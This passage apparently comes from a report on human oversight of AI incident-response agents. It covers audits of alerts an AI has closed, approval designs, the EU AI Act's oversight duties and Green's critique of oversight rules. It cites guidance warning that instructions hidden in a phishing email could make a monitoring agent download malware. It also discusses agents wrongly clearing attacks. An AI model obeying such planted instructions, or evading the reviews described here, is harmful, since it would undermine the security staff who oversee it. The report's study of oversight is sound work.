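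In the earlier example, an AI closes 400 alerts a day and analysts recheck 20 of them at random. Over 30 days, they check 600 of 12,000 closed alerts. If they find no missed attacks, as many as about 0.5% of the closed alerts, or 60, could still be attacks. A random audit of this size can reveal a high error rate, but it catches few individual errors.

To catch more attacks, the team could recheck the closed alerts most likely to have been misjudged. In ALERT-BENCH, 18% of the alerts that agents closed after finding no records were attacks, so rechecking 20 of those would have uncovered about four. Attacks were much more common in that benchmark than in a real SOC, but an empty search is still a sensible reason to recheck an alert. The team would still need the random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

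Auditors should not see the AI's verdict, because analysts in Microsoft's trial missed more of the attacks the AI had wrongly cleared when they could see its verdict. Based on that trial, rechecking 20 emails a day without the AI would take about 48 minutes and raise six or seven false alarms.

### The designs compared

| Design | What a person reviews | Delay or time added | Error it addresses | Strength of evidence |
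|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules by blast radius and reversibility | Actions that are risky or hard to undo | None for allowed actions; a normal review for the rest | Approval fatigue and queues | Weak: expert judgment and a simulation with no comparison group |
| Rules written by users | Actions set to "ask" | No reliable saving | Approval fatigue | One trial, in which people blocked fewer unrequested actions |
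| Consequence-based requests | Combined effect of an action and earlier steps | About 17 seconds more than a short request | Commission errors | One trial with 80 volunteers; uncertain gain over a full log |
| Cost-matched confidence | Alerts above a threshold | More false alarms to investigate | Missed attacks | Simulated reviewers only |
| Cognitive forcing | The case itself, then the AI's answer | 30 seconds for a wait; possibly a whole investigation for deciding first | Commission errors | Moderate for novices; untested on containment |
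| Failure training | Faults that the AI may not flag | None during an incident | Omission errors | One small experiment |
| Planted tests | Real requests mixed with false ones | About 4% more reviews | Either kind, depending on the test | Established in airports; apparently untested in SOCs |
| Audits without the AI's verdict | A sample of closed alerts | No delay; about 48 minutes a day for 20 emails | Missed attacks | Calculated from one trial |

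Some of these designs are practical only in combination. A 30-second wait is a minor delay for one request a night but adds 25 minutes across fifty, so a team has to cut the number of requests before it slows each one down. Cutting them should also leave a larger share of wrong requests among those that remain. This did not make reviewers more careful in Yan's trial when an AI model filtered out harmless actions first.

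## Legal duties and official guidance on human oversight

Security teams have mostly been free to choose their own approval designs. A European Union law requires human oversight of some AI systems, but it probably doesn't cover most incident-response tools, and its oversight duties don't begin until December 2027. National cyber agencies recommend human approval for risky actions, but private companies don't have to follow this advice.

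### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, divided between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The current rule on human oversight, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

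As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people who oversee it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state

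This list doesn't require human approval before each action. People could also override the system during a veto window, or in a later review if they can still reverse the action. Full automation is harder to reconcile with the article because nobody looks at individual outputs. A provider might still argue that monitoring the system as a whole is proportionate when each action can do little harm.

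Article 14 requires advance confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. A second person may add less than lawmakers hoped, since pairs of students in Skitka's study made as many errors as students working alone. However, those pairs shared one cockpit, whereas the Act requires separate checks.

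Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and that the Act's drafting history doesn't explain why. The Act requires providers to make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias, but it doesn't require anyone to show that overseers are less biased as a result. The experiments described earlier give little reason to think awareness is enough, since pilots who knew that a fire alert needed confirmation shut the engine down anyway.

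Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the causes of automation bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it can't stop a SOC from sending one analyst forty requests an hour. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Enforcement would still be difficult, because an inspector can confirm that a warning exists and that staff took a course, but not that an analyst had either in mind when deciding on a request.

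### Whether incident-response tools are high-risk

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if that product needs an outside assessment before sale. Or it can have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as serving as a safety component in critical infrastructure.

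For infrastructure, the Act's recital 55 answers most of the question. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the passage, under which components meant "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components. A recital guides the interpretation of an EU law but is not itself binding. The draft guidelines take the same position and narrow the category further. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a system falls within it only if it meets three conditions:

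- its intended use is as a safety component
- that use concerns digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity
- the authorities have designated the organization using it as a critical entity under a separate EU directive

The same product could therefore be high-risk at a power company and unregulated at a retailer.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists an AI that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks for attacks as an example of an out-of-scope system. But that tool only alerts security staff, and it runs separately from the equipment that controls the grid. An agent that contains an attack by disconnecting a substation's controller could cut off the power. Its provider could still argue that its purpose is solely cybersecurity, but the Commission's example would support that argument less. The Commission also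 excludes patrol robots and an outage-warning tool, partly because they can't act on what they detect, which suggests that authority to act matters.

The cybersecurity exclusion does not cover agents that repair outages. Most of these agents would probably not count as high-risk anyway, because the Commission treats software for managing trouble tickets or predicting network load as a matter of service quality. But its examples of high-risk systems include an AI that supports decisions about shutting down part of a power grid.

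The product route is less settled. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) reports that the draft guidelines identify cybersecurity AI as potentially in scope under this route. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the definition of a safety component to mean one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure endangers them. Security software inside a connected medical device might meet the second test if a false alarm could stop the device.

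These boundaries don't depend on how much damage an action could do. Hospitals are not on the infrastructure list, so it normally wouldn't cover an agent that wrongly disconnects a patient-record server, even if doctors lose access to the records during an operation. The exclusion is not evidence that the agent is safe to run without human approval. A tool that scores employees as possible insider threats may be covered on separate grounds, because Annex III also includes some systems that monitor workers' behavior.

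### When the duties begin

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The amending regulation, which took effect that July, moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others are still in development. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to draw on research into automation bias, and the delay leaves time for that.

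Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030, according to McCann FitzGerald. It is unclear whether replacing an agent's language model counts as a significant change. There is a good case that it should, because a new model can greatly change an agent's error rate, as the triage benchmarks showed.

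A much weaker duty already applies to any EU organization whose SOC uses an AI agent. Since February 2025, Article 4 has required providers and deployers of all AI systems to address their staff's AI literacy. As amended, it requires them to take measures that support literacy, but not to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. A course on automation bias would probably count as such a measure.

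### Official advice on automatic action

NIST's incident-response guide, by Nelson and colleagues, suggests both automatic and manual containment, but it is voluntary for organizations outside government. Cloudaware's *RS.MI-01* lists the examples from NIST's broader Cybersecurity Framework, which include antivirus software that contains threats automatically and an outside security provider that acts on the organization's behalf. With an outside provider, the person who decides may never have met the employee whose account is affected.

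NIST's examples of automatic containment are mostly tools that follow settings chosen in advance. They support allowing some containment without approval, but only weakly support letting a language model decide what to contain.

In May 2026, six cyber agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on AI agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) warns that an attacker could hide instructions in a phishing email to make an email-monitoring agent download malware. A triage agent that reads reported emails faces this risk constantly. The Australian Signals Directorate's summary of the guidance (2026) advises organizations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks.

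According to Cybersecurity Dive, the agencies recommend human approval for actions "where the cost of error is high," and give system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records as examples. The worked example also favored approval when errors would do serious harm. But a reset is sometimes the least disruptive repair, and waiting for approval may prolong an outage. A team would do better to judge each reset by the harm an error would cause than to treat every reset as risky.

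In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) similarly advised organizations using agents for cyber defense to seek approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions" and to give agents only the permissions they need. In August, after an incident involving an AI agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended that a person review, approve and monitor agents' actions. It also warned individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks, so the August advice may not have been written for SOCs.

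The Digital Transformation Agency uses stronger language for Australian government bodies, which must keep a person either "in the loop" or "on the loop." Being in the loop usually means approving actions, and being on the loop usually means supervising them with the power to step in. Agencies can therefore choose something like an approval gate or something closer to a veto window or after-the-fact review, but they should let people intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

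| Rule or advice | Who it binds | Is human approval needed before an action? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Only for remote biometric identification | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | No | Applies now |
| NIST incident-response guide | Voluntary outside government | No; it suggests both automatic and manual containment | Current since April 2025 |
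| Joint guidance from six agencies | Nobody | Advised where errors are costly | Current since May 2026 |

CISA, one of the six agencies, has also pressed for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents. The two positions conflict mainly when the only action fast enough to stop an attack could itself do great harm.

Advice about approving high-impact actions also doesn't cover the alerts an AI closes, since few teams would consider closing an alert high-impact. To cover those alerts, a team would need to apply the joint guidance's recommendations for continuous monitoring and checks on agents' outputs.

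### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, others protect an official's discretion to overrule it, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them depend on people being able to recognize and correct an algorithm's mistakes, and Green concluded from the research that people generally can't do this reliably.

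He argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. The promise of a human check makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, so an agency may adopt one it would otherwise have rejected. When the algorithm does harm, its vendor and the agency can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic institute, similarly criticizes people who treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once someone is watching it.

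The trials described earlier partly support Green, since reviewers missed many of the planted errors. But in the worked example, even a weak check was worth having for the $400,000 action. Green was also writing about government decisions, such as those in criminal justice, where a delay of a few minutes rarely matters and a mistake may never come to light. In incident response, a mistake can surface quickly, because an employee whose account an AI has wrongly disabled will usually complain the next morning.

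A security operations center (SOC) that would never let an AI agent shut down servers on its own may allow it once an analyst must approve each shutdown, without checking whether the analyst can tell a good request from a bad one. The approval step then increases the number of dangerous actions the agent can take.

Green proposes to shift the burden of proof to government agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval.

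The demand for evidence would suit incident response because a SOC can test its reviewers with planted errors. Reviewers would have to stop at least 12 of 50 planted errors to show with 95% confidence that they catch more than the 14% needed for the $400,000 action. The test would cost little compared with wrongly disconnecting one server. A team would need separate evidence for analysts handling many requests during an attack. Public review is less suitable for a private company, which can't publish the details of its defenses, but an auditor or regulator could examine the results privately.

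### The case for a named decision-maker

A defender of oversight rules can accept that catch rates are low and still want a person to make the decision. On this view, oversight exists partly so that someone has to answer for what happened. The clerk who loses access on payday can ask that person for reasons, and the employer can require that person to explain and correct the decision. A language model can generate an explanation, but it can't owe anyone compensation or lose its job. Naming a person may also improve the system indirectly, since an analyst who must answer for approvals has reason to demand more time or better evidence.

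This argument depends on the named person having real control over the outcome. An analyst who receives a one-line request and has no way to check it lacks that control, and the people who designed the request and set the staffing levels have more influence. Holding pilots accountable had no significant effect on their errors, but this doesn't undermine the argument, which doesn't assume that accountability makes people more careful.

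It would usually be fairer to hold responsible the person who decided what the agent may do without approval. In Zeltser's matrix, described in the previous section, the SOC manager is accountable for each type of work, whether or not an analyst approves individual actions. The manager can change the agent's permissions, hire reviewers or switch the agent off. A manager with these powers can be accountable even for a fully automated agent, so accountability alone is not a reason to require approval of every action.

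The case for human approval is stronger when an action could endanger people. Suppose an AI proposes disconnecting a hospital's records in November while surgeons are operating. A manager who wrote a rule in March could not have known about the operation. The hospital's patients may reasonably expect that someone who did know made the decision and could have refused. To review the proposal properly, that person needs a request that mentions the operation and leaves enough time to call the operating room.
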